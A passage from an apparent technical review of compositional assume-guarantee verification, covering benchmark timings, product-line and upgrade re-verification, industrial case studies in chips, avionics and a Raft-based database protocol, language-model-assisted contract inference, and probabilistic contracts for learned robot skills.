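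These eight cases are not equally informative. In one, Dardik and colleagues had added a counter that grows forever but has no effect on the property. TLC can never finish listing the states, but their tool drops the counter because it shares no actions with the rest of the system. Two others are lock protocols with parameters set to 20, for which the tool needed 61 states and one or two seconds.

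The number of pieces was a good guide to where splitting helps. In all eleven entries with at least four pieces, the hand-chosen combination was faster than TLC on one thread. On four threads, the automatic version was faster in ten of the eleven. Most of TLC's wins were on systems with one to three pieces, many of which it finished in a few seconds.

The most practical lesson from this benchmark seems to be to run both methods in parallel. This takes extra processor time, but the engineer does not have to predict which method will perform better. The results for the splits by Nam and Alur and by Zhu and colleagues suggest that such predictions are unreliable.

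### Later work on invariants and code

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Dardik and Kang search for invariants rather than listing states. They use an existing tool, Endive, to look for a separate invariant for each component. For the full two-phase commit protocol, they compare this approach with running Endive on the whole system. They also used the compositional approach to find an invariant semi-automatically for a second protocol, which no automatic method they knew of, including Endive, could handle. They report that the approach can be more efficient and can give more concise proofs. Shorter invariants would partly answer Lamport's objection that decomposition only adds work, but two case studies, one of which needed human help, don't show how often to expect them.

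*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) makes the comparison on ordinary program code. Its tool, BMC-Agent, uses language-model agents to propose a contract for each function and a bounded model checker, which explores runs only up to a fixed limit, to check the function against its contract. If the checker reports a counterexample that could not happen in the real program, the agents revise the contracts and pass the changes on to the function's callers and callees. The tool found bugs in real device drivers that whole-program checking could not reach. The agents also decide how to run the checker, so dividing the program may not account for the whole gain. Because the checks are bounded, a clean result covers only runs within the limit.

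### What the timings leave out about reuse

All these benchmarks measure the time to verify one fixed system from scratch. For a library of skills, the time to verify the system again after someone replaces a part matters more. An assumption from the first proof may still work, and then the verifier does not have to learn a new one.

The figures from Păsăreanu and colleagues give a minimum for how often an assumption must be reused before learning it saves time. On the first Chiron property with five artists, learning took 6.6 seconds and a whole-system check took 1.2 seconds. Even if checking a replacement component against the stored assumption took no time, learning would save time overall only after five replacements. For the gas station with five customers, it would take 60 replacements. For the rover with six users, learning is worthwhile without any reuse because the whole-system check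 produced no verdict.

The real thresholds are higher, since each new check takes some time and some replacements will violate the old assumption. None of these benchmarks measures how often such violations occur. They could be frequent, because the learners stop at the first assumption that works with the original component.

Automatic splitting may also choose parts that make the proof fast but that no one would replace as a unit. Recomp-Verify divides the transaction manager between two components, so a new transaction manager could invalidate work on both. Partitioning by variables may group half of one module with half of another. For reuse, the boundaries have to follow the pieces that engineers replace, even if another split would make the first proof faster.

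The benchmark models also grow differently from a skill library. Most are enlarged by adding identical users, customers or databases, which all interact with the rest of the system through the same few actions. Adding a sixth rover user, for example, adds two states to the assumption but leaves its form mostly unchanged. A new skill is usually unlike the existing ones and may add new facts to the interface, such as whether a cup is full or a door is open. These benchmarks don't show how much an assumption grows when the new component is of a different kind.

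## Experiments on re-verifying new combinations

The closest evidence on reusing proofs in new combinations comes from software product lines, where developers build many programs from one set of optional features, and from upgrades, where a new version of a component replaces the old one. In both cases, we can compare the one-time effort of the first proofs with the effort of verifying each later combination.

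### Three ways to verify a product line

A feature is a piece of behaviour that users can recognise, such as encryption in an e-mail program. A product is a base program with a selection of features, so n optional features give up to 2^n products. According to *A Core Calculus for Type-safe Product Lines of C Programs* (2026), the March 2019 version of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, has 671,617 features.

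Product-based verification checks every product separately. Feature-based verification checks each feature against a contract and then checks only that the chosen features' contracts are compatible, so it is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. Family-based verification puts all the features into a single program and checks that program once.

Apel, von Rhein and colleagues (2013), in *Strategies for Product-Line Verification*, call this single program a product simulator. Each feature has a true/false variable, and if-statements check it to decide whether the feature's code runs. The model checker leaves the variables open and explores every permitted combination. Products share one search path until a feature makes them behave differently. If they later reach states that differ only in the feature variables, the checker merges their paths.

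Apel and colleagues used six product lines to compare this approach with checking every product. Three had versions in both C and Java, which makes nine implementations. The table shows the reported times summed over all the properties checked.

| Implementation | Products | Every product | Family-based | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail (Java) | 40 | 327 s | 149 s | 46% |
| E-mail (C) | 40 | 2,194 s | 1,700 s | 77% |
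| Elevator (Java) | 20 | 715 s | 378 s | 53% |
| Elevator (C) | 20 | 218 s | 25 s | 11% |
| Mine pump (Java) | 64 | 888 s | 42 s | 5% |
| Mine pump (C) | 64 | 521 s | 18 s | 3% |
| AJStats, code statistics | 200 | 428 s | 59 s | 14% |
| GPL, graph library | 42 | 79 s | 5 s | 6% |
| ZipMe, compression | 10 | 22 s | 4.5 s | 21% |

On average, family-based checking took 73% less time. The check runs only once, since its result covers every permitted product. For the mine pump in C, it took about as long as checking two average products out of 64, so it saves time when more than about two products need checking. For the e-mail system in C, it took as long as checking three quarters of the products, and for three of the ten properties it was slower than checking every product. Apel and colleagues found that the savings depend largely on how much of their execution the products share.

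They also tried checking only a sample of products. A sample chosen to cover every pair of features took 60% less time on average. It found at least one faulty product for every property that any product violated, but it often missed most of the faulty products. The test favored this method because all the faults came from single features or pairs. *Strategies for Analyzing Configurable Systems* reports that for a system as large as the Linux kernel, even working out a meaningful sample is a great obstacle.

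Apel and colleagues left feature-based verification out of the experiment because they had no practical tools or case studies for it. The experiment therefore has no timing for the most relevant strategy here. A family-based result also covers only the features in the simulator. Adding another feature changes the program, so the check has to run again.

### What a feature's interface has to store

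An existing feature-based method worked on small models. Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2002), in *Verifying Cross-Cutting Features as Open Systems*, tested it on an e-mail system designed by Robert Hall of AT&T Labs. Each message passes through a series of features, such as signing, encryption and forwarding, and each feature is a small state machine.

Unlike running components side by side, connecting features in sequence can add behaviour, because a message that used to leave the system can now go on to another feature. Proofs about a single feature therefore don't automatically carry over.

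The method relies on how model checkers handle CTL, the branching-time logic in which Li and colleagues write their properties. The checker labels each state with the parts of the property that are true there, and these labels depend only on what can happen from that state onwards. This makes it possible to check a new feature without searching the old ones again:

1. Verify a property of the existing product, and store the labels on the states where a new feature can be inserted.
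2. Attach placeholder states to the entry and exits of the new feature. Copy onto the exit placeholders the labels of the states that will follow.
3. Run the model checker on the new feature alone. If the entry placeholder receives all the labels stored for that point, the property survives.

A similar check in the other direction tests whether the existing product preserves the new feature's own properties.

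Features also affect each other through data. The forwarding feature has no variable recording whether a message is encrypted, so the checker has to treat that fact as unknown. *Modular Verification of Open Features Using Three-Valued Model Checking* (Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2005) uses an optimistic and a pessimistic pass. A property is safe if it holds in the pessimistic pass and violated if it fails in the optimistic one. Any other result is inconclusive, and someone has to analyse the composed product.

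A new feature can change what a property means. For a remailer, which hides the sender's identity, "anonymous" at first means only that the remailer has removed the sender's details. Once the system has a signing feature, an anonymous message must also be unsigned. To prepare for such changes, Li and colleagues check each property assuming that a later feature will add a condition to such a term, and again assuming that it will relax one. The interface stores the labels from all these checks. If a term changes in a way the designer did not expect, the old feature may need verifying again.

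### Failures that appear only in combination

Hall had found 26 undesirable interactions by hand, and the 2005 method detected 16 of them. Each property held in the feature mainly responsible for it and failed when other features joined. In five cases, the stored information was enough to reveal the failure without further model checking. In the others, the checker had to examine only the part being added or the part it was joining, not the full combination.

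One failure occurred only when encryption, decryption and forwarding were combined. The system must never decrypt a message and then send it out unprotected. Encryption and decryption together meet this requirement because decryption does not send anything, and encryption and forwarding together meet it because the message stays encrypted. With all three features, the system can decrypt a message and then forward it in the clear. Testing every pair of features would miss this failure. Comparing contracts pair by pair would catch it only if the handover condition recorded that the message had once been encrypted.

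Of the ten interactions the method did not detect, three involved human concepts such as rudeness, and two involved properties that CTL cannot express. Three were too simple to show up at the model's level of detail. One depended on a message splitting into two copies, and one required a different remailer.

This is good evidence that separate checks can find failures of combination, but it gives little indication of how much work they take. Li and colleagues give no times because their state machines were too small for the times to mean much. They also took the properties from interactions that Hall had already found, so the study cannot show how often an ordinary new combination would pass. Each property of each feature needs a one-off set of checks. Adding a feature then requires at least one check for most of the properties stored at that point, so the work of adding a feature increases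 as the product grows. Li and colleagues worry that the interfaces themselves could become excessive in a system with hundreds of features.

The soundness proof also assumes that joining features creates no new cycles, but a robot may go back and repeat a failed grasp. In *Parameterized Interfaces for Open System Verification of Product Lines*, Blundell, Fisler and colleagues present a later method for features that share data, but it cannot handle circular compositions either. In *A Modular Model Checking Algorithm for Cyclic Feature Compositions*, Wang (2005) proposes an algorithm that can, and proves it sound. The algorithm reduces the design to a smaller state machine containing only what matters to the property, then runs a modified model checker on that machine.

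### One proof for every configuration

*Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2026) combines contracts with a single result for a whole family of systems. In these systems, a scheduler runs a set of processes in repeated cycles. Each process belongs to a class, such as a type of railway signal. A configuration specifies how many processes of each class there are and how they are connected, and the number of possible configurations is unlimited.

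Their tool automatically generates a contract for each class, describing what one process can do in one step. An engineer supplies an invariant for the whole system. The tool then proves that the invariant holds at the start and that a step by any one process preserves it, whatever order the processes run in. By induction, the invariant holds for any number of processes. The proof may use rules about permitted configurations, for example that two sets of objects never overlap. Verifying a new configuration then only requires checking that it obeys those rules.

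One test used a robot controller that must never move towards an obstacle its sensors have detected. An earlier version had a fixed number of sensors. Cimatti and colleagues allowed any number and proved the property in 18 seconds, after extending the property by hand to obtain a suitable invariant.

They also verified two industrial railway systems. For the signal controller, checking the class contracts took 910 seconds in the fastest version, and proving that the signals show the right colours took another 13 seconds. For a system that protects workers on the track, they proved 25 safety properties in 497 seconds, though four of the properties needed extra invariants written by hand. The same properties took 16,708 seconds with an older encoding and an older proof strategy, so changing both made this step more than thirty times faster.

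Cimatti and colleagues do not report how long it takes to check a new configuration against the rules or compare their method with verifying configurations one at a time. Checking the rules should be quick, since they concern only the system's fixed layout. But a configuration can use only classes that the proof already covers. A new class would need its own contract and a proof that its steps preserve the invariant. If the invariant had to change, the existing classes would need to be checked against the new invariant.

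### Reusing assumptions after an upgrade

Sharygina, Chaki and colleagues (2005) measure the savings most directly, in *Dynamic Component Substitutability Analysis*. They ask whether an upgraded component still provides everything the old version did, and whether the whole system still meets its safety properties. The second question matters even if the upgrade only adds behaviour, because the new behaviour may cause a violation elsewhere.

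Sharygina and colleagues keep the table of answers that the L* algorithm built while learning each assumption. An upgrade to a component can make some of those answers wrong, so the researchers ask the stored questions again, correct the table, and continue learning from there. They prove that L* still reaches the right result from any table whose entries are correct. In a chain of components, an upgrade affects only the assumptions from that component onwards.

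The experiments used a communication protocol from the engineering company ABB, written in C, with seven components and more than a million combined states. Three upgrades each changed a single component, and a fourth changed two components together. Each upgrade both removed and added behaviour.

| Upgrade | Property | First proof | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write queue | 1 | 2,260 ms | 13 ms |
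| Write queue | 2 | 1,694 ms | 14 ms |
| Message queue, first upgrade | 1 | 3,286 ms | 17 ms |
| Message queue, first upgrade | 2 | 805 ms | 10 ms |
| Message queue, second upgrade | 1 | 3,624 ms | 17 ms |
| Message queue, second upgrade | 2 | 1,649 ms | 14 ms |
| Both queues | 1 | 1,102 ms | 24 ms |

Rechecking was between 46 and 213 times faster than the first proof, an assume-guarantee proof for which the assumptions had to be learned from scratch. The figures therefore measure the speedup from keeping old assumptions. Sharygina and colleagues do not give a time for whole-system checking, and the saving over a fresh whole-system check could be smaller.

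The old assumptions were sufficient in all seven cases, and no upgrade caused a violation. These are the easiest conditions for reuse. The experiment does not show how long rechecking takes when an upgrade breaks an assumption, as Output′ did in the channel example. Seven successes are also weak evidence about how often upgrades break assumptions. If one upgrade in three did, seven independent trials would all succeed about 6% of the time. These seven were not independent, since they involved one protocol and two properties.

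### How closely these resemble skills

E-mail features resemble skills in that separate developers can write them, they act one after another, and each changes facts that later ones depend on. A message may reach a feature already encrypted or signed, much as a cup may reach a skill already full or tilted. The interactions Hall found therefore suggest that a sequence of skills from a library could fail even if every skill met its own contract.

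The savings from family-based checking are less likely to carry over to trained skills. Apel and colleagues' tool combines features in a fixed order, so choosing the features determines the product, whereas skills can be repeated and reordered. Family-based checking also depends on products sharing much of their execution, and two separately trained policies may share very little. Even ordinary software may lose this advantage. *Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) describes product families in which developers keep only a specification and generate each product's code afresh, with no guarantee that the products share any code.

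The ABB results apply better to a retrained skill than to a new one. When a new grasping policy replaces an old one, there is an earlier assumption to test, and much of the new policy's behaviour may be similar to the old one's. A skill for a task the robot has never done has no earlier assumption to reuse. It is more like a new e-mail feature, which requires fresh checks under Li and colleagues' method and for which there are no useful timings.

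All these methods also need a model that a checker can search, and a trained policy does not come with one.

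## Case reports from chips, aircraft, databases and systems code

Benchmark studies start from models that researchers have already prepared for a checker, but in industrial work someone first has to write the contracts. Case reports are the main evidence on how much work that takes and how it goes wrong. They can't show how often the method succeeds, because teams seldom publish the attempts they abandon and many designs are secret. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) recall taking an extremely long time to find a realistic example they could share. Most reports also don't measure how much the method saves, because few teams verify the same system both whole and in parts.

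### Chips

In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) applied assume-guarantee reasoning to large verification problems. It gave them no instant solutions, and success depended critically on building suitable abstraction modules, simplified stand-ins for parts of the design. To show that a detailed design matched a simpler description, they also had to build witness modules, which spell out how the two correspond. Each kind of module created a need for more of the other, so they had to repeat the process.

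By 2015, engineers at chip companies were using the method routinely, because a whole chip is too large for a model checker. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, who work at the verification company Oski Technology and the chip makers NVIDIA and Ikanos, describe the procedure in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*. They attach a small monitor to the interface between two units, containing the properties each side must guarantee. To check unit A, they remove unit B's logic, assume B's properties and check A's. They then check B the same way, assuming A's properties. If nothing fails, they conclude that the combined design has all the properties.

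Agarwal and colleagues show by example that the simpler method is unsound for liveness properties and, in a few situations, for safety properties. McMillan's circular rule would be safer, but the engineer has to order the properties and write complicated formulas in SystemVerilog, the language of the designs.

One case involves a loop with no delay. Unit A sets a signal f, and unit B immediately copies it to a signal g. The engineers want f and g to always be true, and they add a third property, that g is false whenever f is false. A's check assumes the two properties of g, which together imply that f is true, whatever A does. B's check assumes that f is true, so g is true as well. If f is true at reset, every check passes, even if A later makes f false. Commercial tools warn about such a loop in the wiring, but not when it arises from the properties.

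In another example, the check can miss a bug in a queue. Unit A sends packets to unit B, which has room for eight, and a monitor counts the packets waiting. A's property is that it never sends a packet that would take the count above 8, and B's is that it never removes a packet from an empty queue. Suppose a bug makes B do so. The four-bit counter then wraps from 0 to 15, which violates A's property in the next cycle. B's check assumes A's property, so the run has no permitted next step. Some tools discard any run that leads to such a dead end, because engineers often create dead ends on purpose to rule out unwanted inputs. These tools discard every run that shows the bug and report that B is correct. The language standard doesn't specify how to treat dead ends, and commercial tools differ. Rewriting A's property as "when the count is exactly 8, A does not send" avoids this dead end.

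The third example is a deadlock, taken from a simplified version of a real design. A slave unit sends read and write responses to a master unit, and each unit keeps both kinds in a single two-place queue. The slave sends the first half of a read response and then a write response, which fill the master's queue. The slave's queue now holds a second write response, with the other half of the read response behind it. The master doesn't accept another write response until it has the whole read response, but the slave can't send the rest until the master accepts the write response.

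The master must eventually accept every write response, and the slave must eventually complete every read response. Both properties fail when the engineers check the two units together, but pass when they check each unit separately and assume the other's property, because each assumption rules out the deadlock. This is a commercial example of the circular liveness fallacy. McMillan's rule would have prevented the mistake, since the checks it requires fail on this design.

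Replacing "eventually" with a deadline also exposes the deadlock, because a missed deadline occurs at a specific step and the first-violation argument applies again. If the master has 8 cycles to accept a write response, the slave fails when its deadline is 9 cycles or less. At 10 or 11 both units fail, and at 12 or more only the master fails. Agarwal and colleagues found no pair of deadlines that let both units pass. Setting deadlines takes some trial and error, because one that is too short flags correct behaviour as an error.

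Even writing a liveness property is risky. Before 2009, one common SystemVerilog expression meant "if a happens, b eventually follows". Under the 2009 standard, the same expression is true of every design, and tools usually don't warn about this.

Agarwal and colleagues don't estimate how often engineers make these mistakes. Each mistake produces a clean result from a standard tool, so engineers have no obvious reason to look for it. In a library of reusable components, one contract proved with such a mistake could invalidate the verdict on every combination that uses it.

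### Aircraft

Engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, had an advantage in writing contracts because aircraft software components already have detailed requirements under certification guidelines. In *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2012) used these requirements as guarantees and took the assumptions from the conditions under which engineers had verified the components. Their tool, AGREE, then uses the contracts to check each component's assumptions and the requirement on the whole system, so a system of n components needs n + 1 checks.

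Cofer (2012), in slides also titled *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*, illustrates this with a three-component system that receives an input below 10 and must keep its output below 50.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | input below 20 | output less than twice the input |
| B | input below 20 | output less than the input plus 15 |
| C | nothing | output equal to the sum of its two inputs |

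Suppose A feeds B, C adds their outputs, and all values are whole numbers. A's input is at most 9, which satisfies its assumption, so its output is at most 17. That satisfies B's assumption, so B's output is at most 31. The total is then at most 48, which meets the system's requirement. None of these checks requires looking inside a component. If the values could be fractions, the total could be over 54 and the last check would fail.

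The main case was a flight control system with two guidance units, one of which takes over if the other fails. The autopilot must never command a sharp change in pitch, even during a takeover. Among other things, the engineers assumed that the left and right pitch sensors roughly agree and that at least one guidance unit is active. Each component's contract was between half a page and a page long, and a model checker completed the proof for this layer of the design in about five seconds. That time doesn't include proving that each component meets its contract, and Cofer and colleagues don't report how long the contracts took to write.

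They also built a small library of design patterns, each with a contract that engineers prove once and reuse. The pattern for choosing a leader among redundant units assumes that the units communicate in step and that at least one is working. A second pattern guarantees that they communicate in step if the hardware meets certain timing limits, and a third guarantees that at least one is working if the units run on separate hardware. Cofer describes contracts as a principled way of "passing the buck". Here the remaining assumptions are about the hardware, whose timing and failure rates need other kinds of analysis.

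The first version of AGREE treated all components as running in step, with a one-step delay between them. Cofer and colleagues warn that passing verification doesn't ensure that a system is correct if its components run at their own pace.

Brat and colleagues recorded their effort when their team of six applied assume-guarantee reasoning to the guidance and control software of a simulated twin-engine airliner, which a different NASA centre had built.

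| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Building tools | 0.50 |
| Preparing the models | 0.50 |
| Working out the requirements | 0.25 |
| Relating the requirements to the model | 0.50 |
| Stating assumptions about physics | 0.50 |
| Writing the arguments that link components | 0.25 |
| Running the verification | 0.20 |
| Preparing a safety case | 0.50 |

The link arguments and the physical assumptions together took almost four times as long as running the verification. The airliner model had no written requirements, so the team derived 20 properties from federal regulations and Boeing 737 training material. Six needed decomposition because the model checker could not prove them directly within five hours.

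One of the six was that the guidance system can climb at a chosen rate. The team split it into four facts about three components:

1. The flight-path controller switches on when the pilot selects its mode and isn't moving the stick.
2. The altitude controller stays off unless its own mode is selected.
3. When the altitude controller is off, it sends no commands.
4. When the flight-path controller is on, it moves the pitch command in the right direction.

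Together, these show that the correct controller acts alone and gives the right kind of command, but not that the aircraft climbs. The team assumed that the aircraft would respond as expected. Experts confirmed this, but nobody proved it. All but eight of the requirements needed assumptions about physics. A proof about a robot's grasping skill would have a similar gap if it covered the commands to the gripper but not the friction of the cup.

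Brat and colleagues think the direct proofs more likely failed because of a limitation of k-induction, the checker's proof method, than because of state explosion. This method tries to show that a property holds at each step if it held at the k steps before, and some true properties can't be proved this way for any k. If that was the problem, the facts about components would have helped by supplying the extra assumptions the induction needed, much as Lamport's invariants do.

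The work also exposed faults in the model. Some controllers produced output while switched off, and the pilot's manual controls didn't override the autopilot on all three axes. The team had to repair the model before the properties held.

Contracts can also fit together when one of them is not realizable, meaning that no component could meet its guarantee for all permitted inputs. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, give the example of a controller for a liquid mixer. It must open a valve when someone presses "start" and the tank is low, and close the same valve when someone presses "emergency". No controller can do both if someone presses the two buttons at once while the tank is low.

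Mavridou and colleagues found a worse flaw in the contracts for a NASA flight control system with four redundant computers. Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) had worked to formalise and prove the system's requirements using contracts in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*. One guarantee in the specification mentioned only inputs. A component can't control its inputs, so no component could meet that guarantee, and a system-level proof that relied on it would not apply to any real aircraft.

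Checking whether a contract is realizable can take too much computation, so Mavridou and colleagues split each contract into parts and check each part separately. They put requirements in the same part if the requirements share an output or internal variable, directly or through other requirements. They prove that the whole contract is realizable exactly when every part is, provided that the contract's assumptions concern only inputs and every part keeps all of those assumptions. The table shows results for one of their two algorithms.

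| Specification | Parts | Whole | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control computer, rewritten | 38 | over 12 h | 16 s |
| Output signal selection, rewritten | 21 | over 12 h | 641 s |
| Autopilot state machine | 3 | 1,525 s | 7 s |
| Control-loop regulators | 5 | 100 s | 6 s |
| Infusion pump manager | 1 | 11 s | could not split |

The benefit of splitting the contract is smaller than the first row suggests. The other algorithm checked the same contract in 1.1 seconds whole and 13 seconds in parts, and its verdict can be trusted when it finds a contract realizable. It sometimes wrongly reports that a contract is unrealizable, so splitting was more useful in the second row, where the contract really was flawed.

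The way people write requirements also matters. The flight control computer originally had nine long requirements, which split into seven parts, and the slower algorithm timed out on one part. Rewriting the requirements as 79 short ones eliminated the timeout. Three of the twelve specifications didn't split at all, partly because their requirements shared variables for the system's current mode. A skill library could also fail to split if every contract controls some common variable.

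### A database protocol

In the Rockwell Collins and NASA cases, nobody wrote a matching proof for the undivided system. Dardik and Kang wrote one for a protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB, and *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reports the lengths of that proof and the compositional one.

The protocol is based on Raft, a method for keeping identical copies of a log on several servers. The servers elect a leader for a numbered term. The leader records clients' requests as entries in its log, and the other servers copy them. An entry is committed once most servers have it. The safety property is that the servers never commit different entries at the same position in the log.

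Dardik and Kang divided the protocol into three components: the elections, the logs and the set of committed entries. They wrote the contracts between these components by hand. The election component guarantees, among other things, that each term has at most one leader, and the log component assumes this. The log component guarantees that all commits at a given position belong to a single term. This guarantee is enough for the last component to satisfy the safety property.

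They then ran Endive on each component and on the whole protocol. Wherever it failed to find an invariant, they wrote one themselves. A proof checker confirmed every proof.

| | Endive | Clauses in the invariant | Proof steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole protocol | failed | 17 | 1,686 |
| Elections | failed | 7 | 188 |
| Logs | failed | 9 | 123 |
| Committed entries | 20 s | 2 | 61 |

The three component proofs have 372 steps in total, fewer than a quarter of the steps in the whole-system proof. The component invariants have 18 clauses in total, about as many as the whole-system invariant, so the reduction came from having less to prove about each clause. Each component's proof covers only that component's actions and can assume facts such as "one leader per term" without proving them again.

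This is the best evidence among these cases against Lamport's claim that decomposition usually adds work. But it comes from a single protocol, and a more skilful proof of the whole might be shorter. Dardik and Kang don't report how long they spent on the contracts, and they describe automating that work as nontrivial. Endive also failed on two of the three components, so dividing the protocol made automatic proof possible only for the simplest one.

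The time savings were smaller in the other case, the two-phase commit protocol. Endive took 35 seconds to find an invariant for the whole protocol. Searching the components separately took 15 seconds for the databases' resource managers, 30 for the network and 6 for the transaction manager. The component searches finish in 30 seconds if run in parallel, but take 52 on a single processor. The network search accounts for most of that time, so more parallel computing won't reduce the 30 seconds unless the network component is divided further.

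The contracts may be more useful when the protocol changes. Dardik and Kang suggest that engineers could replace the election scheme with another that still guarantees one leader per term. If the new scheme met the whole old contract, only the election proof, which took 188 steps for the original scheme, would need replacing. They didn't try this, so the saving is hypothetical.

### Contracts proposed by language models

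Ordinary code rarely comes with contracts, and writing them by hand for thousands of functions is impractical. BMC-Agent, the tool in *Agentic Model Checking*, uses language models to propose contracts and a bounded model checker, usually CBMC, to test them.

One example is read_u32, a function from an operating system written largely by AI. It reads four consecutive bytes from memory, starting at an address p, without checking that four bytes are available. The tool finds a contract for it as follows:

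1. A language model proposes the assumption that p is not null, meaning that it points somewhere.
2. CBMC finds a counterexample in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes, so the function reads past the end.
3. The tool checks the function's callers and finds that none of them passes such an address.
4. The language model proposes a stronger assumption, that p points to at least four readable bytes.
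5. CBMC checks the function again and finds no error.

The tool next checks the functions that call read_u32. It replaces each call with a stub that can return any value the contract allows, and it checks that four bytes are available to read at that point. In the example, a packet parser checks that a packet has at least eight bytes before it reads the first four. A second function checks that the packet is long enough for all the numbers it should contain. Both functions therefore satisfy the assumption, provided that the packet is as long as its stated length.

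Code outside the program can also call read_u32, and this process doesn't show that those callers will supply four bytes. Similarly, an assumption worked out from a skill's current users might not hold for other users.

Strengthening an assumption is also an easy way to hide a bug, because any counterexample disappears if we assume it can't happen. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a stronger assumption only if a solver finds no known caller that violates it. When the developers ran the tool on 600 functions of the AI-written operating system, it rejected 95 proposals in 611 rounds of refinement. This check covers only the callers the tool has observed, and an accepted assumption may still exclude errors that CBMC had not yet reported.

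The check is bounded because CBMC follows each loop for only a limited number of repetitions. The function that reads the packet's numbers loops once per number, so with a limit of 64, which the developers used in one comparison, a clean result would not cover a packet with hundreds of numbers. The result also depends on which kinds of error the language model selected to check for, and on whether the contract describes what the function is supposed to do. If the check of one function runs out of time, that function's contract remains unproved, and so does any result about a caller that relies on the contract.

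The developers compared BMC-Agent with CBMC alone on 29 tasks based on Linux device drivers, each of which contains a reachable error. BMC-Agent found 18 of the errors, including all 10 that CBMC found. CPAchecker, an established verifier that uses a different technique, found 13. On 27 tasks from a smaller library, BMC-Agent and CBMC had identical results, because BMC-Agent included all the called functions in each check, which made its search almost the same as CBMC's whole-program search.

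All 29 driver tasks contained errors, so they show that the tool can find faults but not that it can prove large programs safe. It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from the contracts, because the developers didn't run a version without them. They did test the tool without three of its other parts, on 47 functions in which the full version had found 11 confirmed bugs. It found 7 without the step that replays counterexamples in a running program, 2 with the checker's settings fixed in advance, and 1 without the language model that judges whether a counterexample is realistic.

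The tool has also found faults in mature software. The developers sent 42 fixes to the maintainers of Linux, who had merged 14 by 23 November 2026. Most of these corrected what a driver does after something else has failed, such as switching off a clock even though the device had failed to suspend. The developers confirmed 68 more defects in eleven other projects, 32 of them in a single bootloader.

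The closest comparison is with FM-Agent, another 2026 system, which also infers contracts for functions but has a language model check them by reasoning. On the AI-written operating system, reviewers confirmed 20 of the 120 possible bugs FM-Agent reported and 21 of the 43 BMC-Agent reported. Using a solver greatly reduced false alarms but yielded only one more confirmed bug. Only four functions appeared on both lists of confirmed bugs. FM-Agent found six cases in which a function broke its documented behaviour, such as reporting success after a partial failure. BMC-Agent found none of that kind but did better on memory and arithmetic errors.

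*Agentic Model Checking* describes two other recent approaches. ConVer takes a property from the user and uses contracts from a language model to build a deductive proof. Code-Augur turns inferred assumptions into assertions and tries to break them with automatically generated inputs. Failing to break an assertion this way is weaker evidence than passing a bounded check, which covers every input within its limits.

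BMC-Agent took about 85 seconds per function on the operating system, and its developers estimate that the language models cost 15 cents per function. At that price, writing contracts need not be the obstacle it was at NASA, at least for simple properties such as memory safety. The tool stores accepted contracts and reloads them when it verifies the code again, but the developers haven't measured how much time this saves after the code changes.

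## Experiments with learned control skills

Even a well-trained grasping policy sometimes drops a cup, so a skill's contract has to specify how often the skill succeeds. A guarantee of success every time would be false. A proof about several skills then has to track how the chances of failure accumulate. Most of the main experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small neural networks in simulation.

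### Contracts with a success probability

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) gives each skill a set of start states, a set of end states and a time limit. The contract requires that, from every start state, the skill reach an end state within the limit with at least a stated probability. A safety condition can take the same form if any violation counts as a failure. In the experiments, a robot crosses a maze where some rooms contain lava, and touching the lava ends the attempt.

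They also require each skill's end states to lie either entirely inside or entirely outside any given skill's set of start states, so the same skills are available next whichever end state the robot reaches.

Suppose n skills run in sequence, each skill's end states are start states of the next, and each succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε from every start state. The first skill succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. If it does, the robot is in a state covered by the second skill's contract, so the second also succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever happened on the way. Repeating the argument gives

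> P(all n skills succeed) ≥ (1 − ε)^n.

| Skills in sequence | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Guaranteeing a 95% success rate over a hundred skills requires each skill to fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts. These figures are lower limits on success, so the real rate may be higher. They also exclude retries, because a single failure ends the job.

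The argument requires the state, like any handover condition, to include everything that later skills depend on, but it doesn't require failures to be independent.

The words "from every start state" are essential. Suppose a carrying skill always works from 99% of its start states and always fails from the other 1%, in which the cup's handle points left, so its average success rate is 99%. If the grasping skill before it always leaves the handle pointing left, the pair never succeeds, although multiplying the averages would predict about 99%. An average is only reliable if the start states occur in the same proportions as in the test, and those proportions depend on the skills that ran before. Replacing the grasping skill can therefore change the carrying skill's success rate.

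### Reusing skills in a new maze

Neary and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for plans that choose among skills, and the proof uses each skill's worst start state. In the experiments, however, they estimate each success probability by running the skill 300 times from randomly chosen start states, which gives an average. They describe these averages as rough estimates of the worst case. The number of runs also limits how long a sequence they could certify. Even if all 300 runs succeed, the average failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that even the average failure rate is no more than one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 runs without a failure.

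In the first experiment, the robot had to reach its goal with probability at least 95%, and each of its actions had a 10% chance of going wrong. A planner chose a route from twelve possible skills and calculated how reliable each one had to be. It began with the shortest route, which used four skills and passed through the lava rooms. One of these skills had to succeed 97% of the time but reached only 88% with its full training budget.

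The planner then switched to a detour of five skills. Each needed a success rate of 99%, which gives 95.1% for the sequence, and all five reached 99%. The measured success rate of the whole system closely matched the planner's predictions during training. This suggests the averages were good enough in this maze, but the experiment doesn't test a case like the cup handle, where one skill consistently leaves the next in a bad state.

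Training the skills separately also took fewer steps, with fewer than two million for all the skills together and about thirty million for a single policy covering the whole maze. In a version with continuous movement, the skills needed 450,000 steps, while the single policy had not succeeded after 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair, because they gave the divided system the start and end states of every skill in advance.

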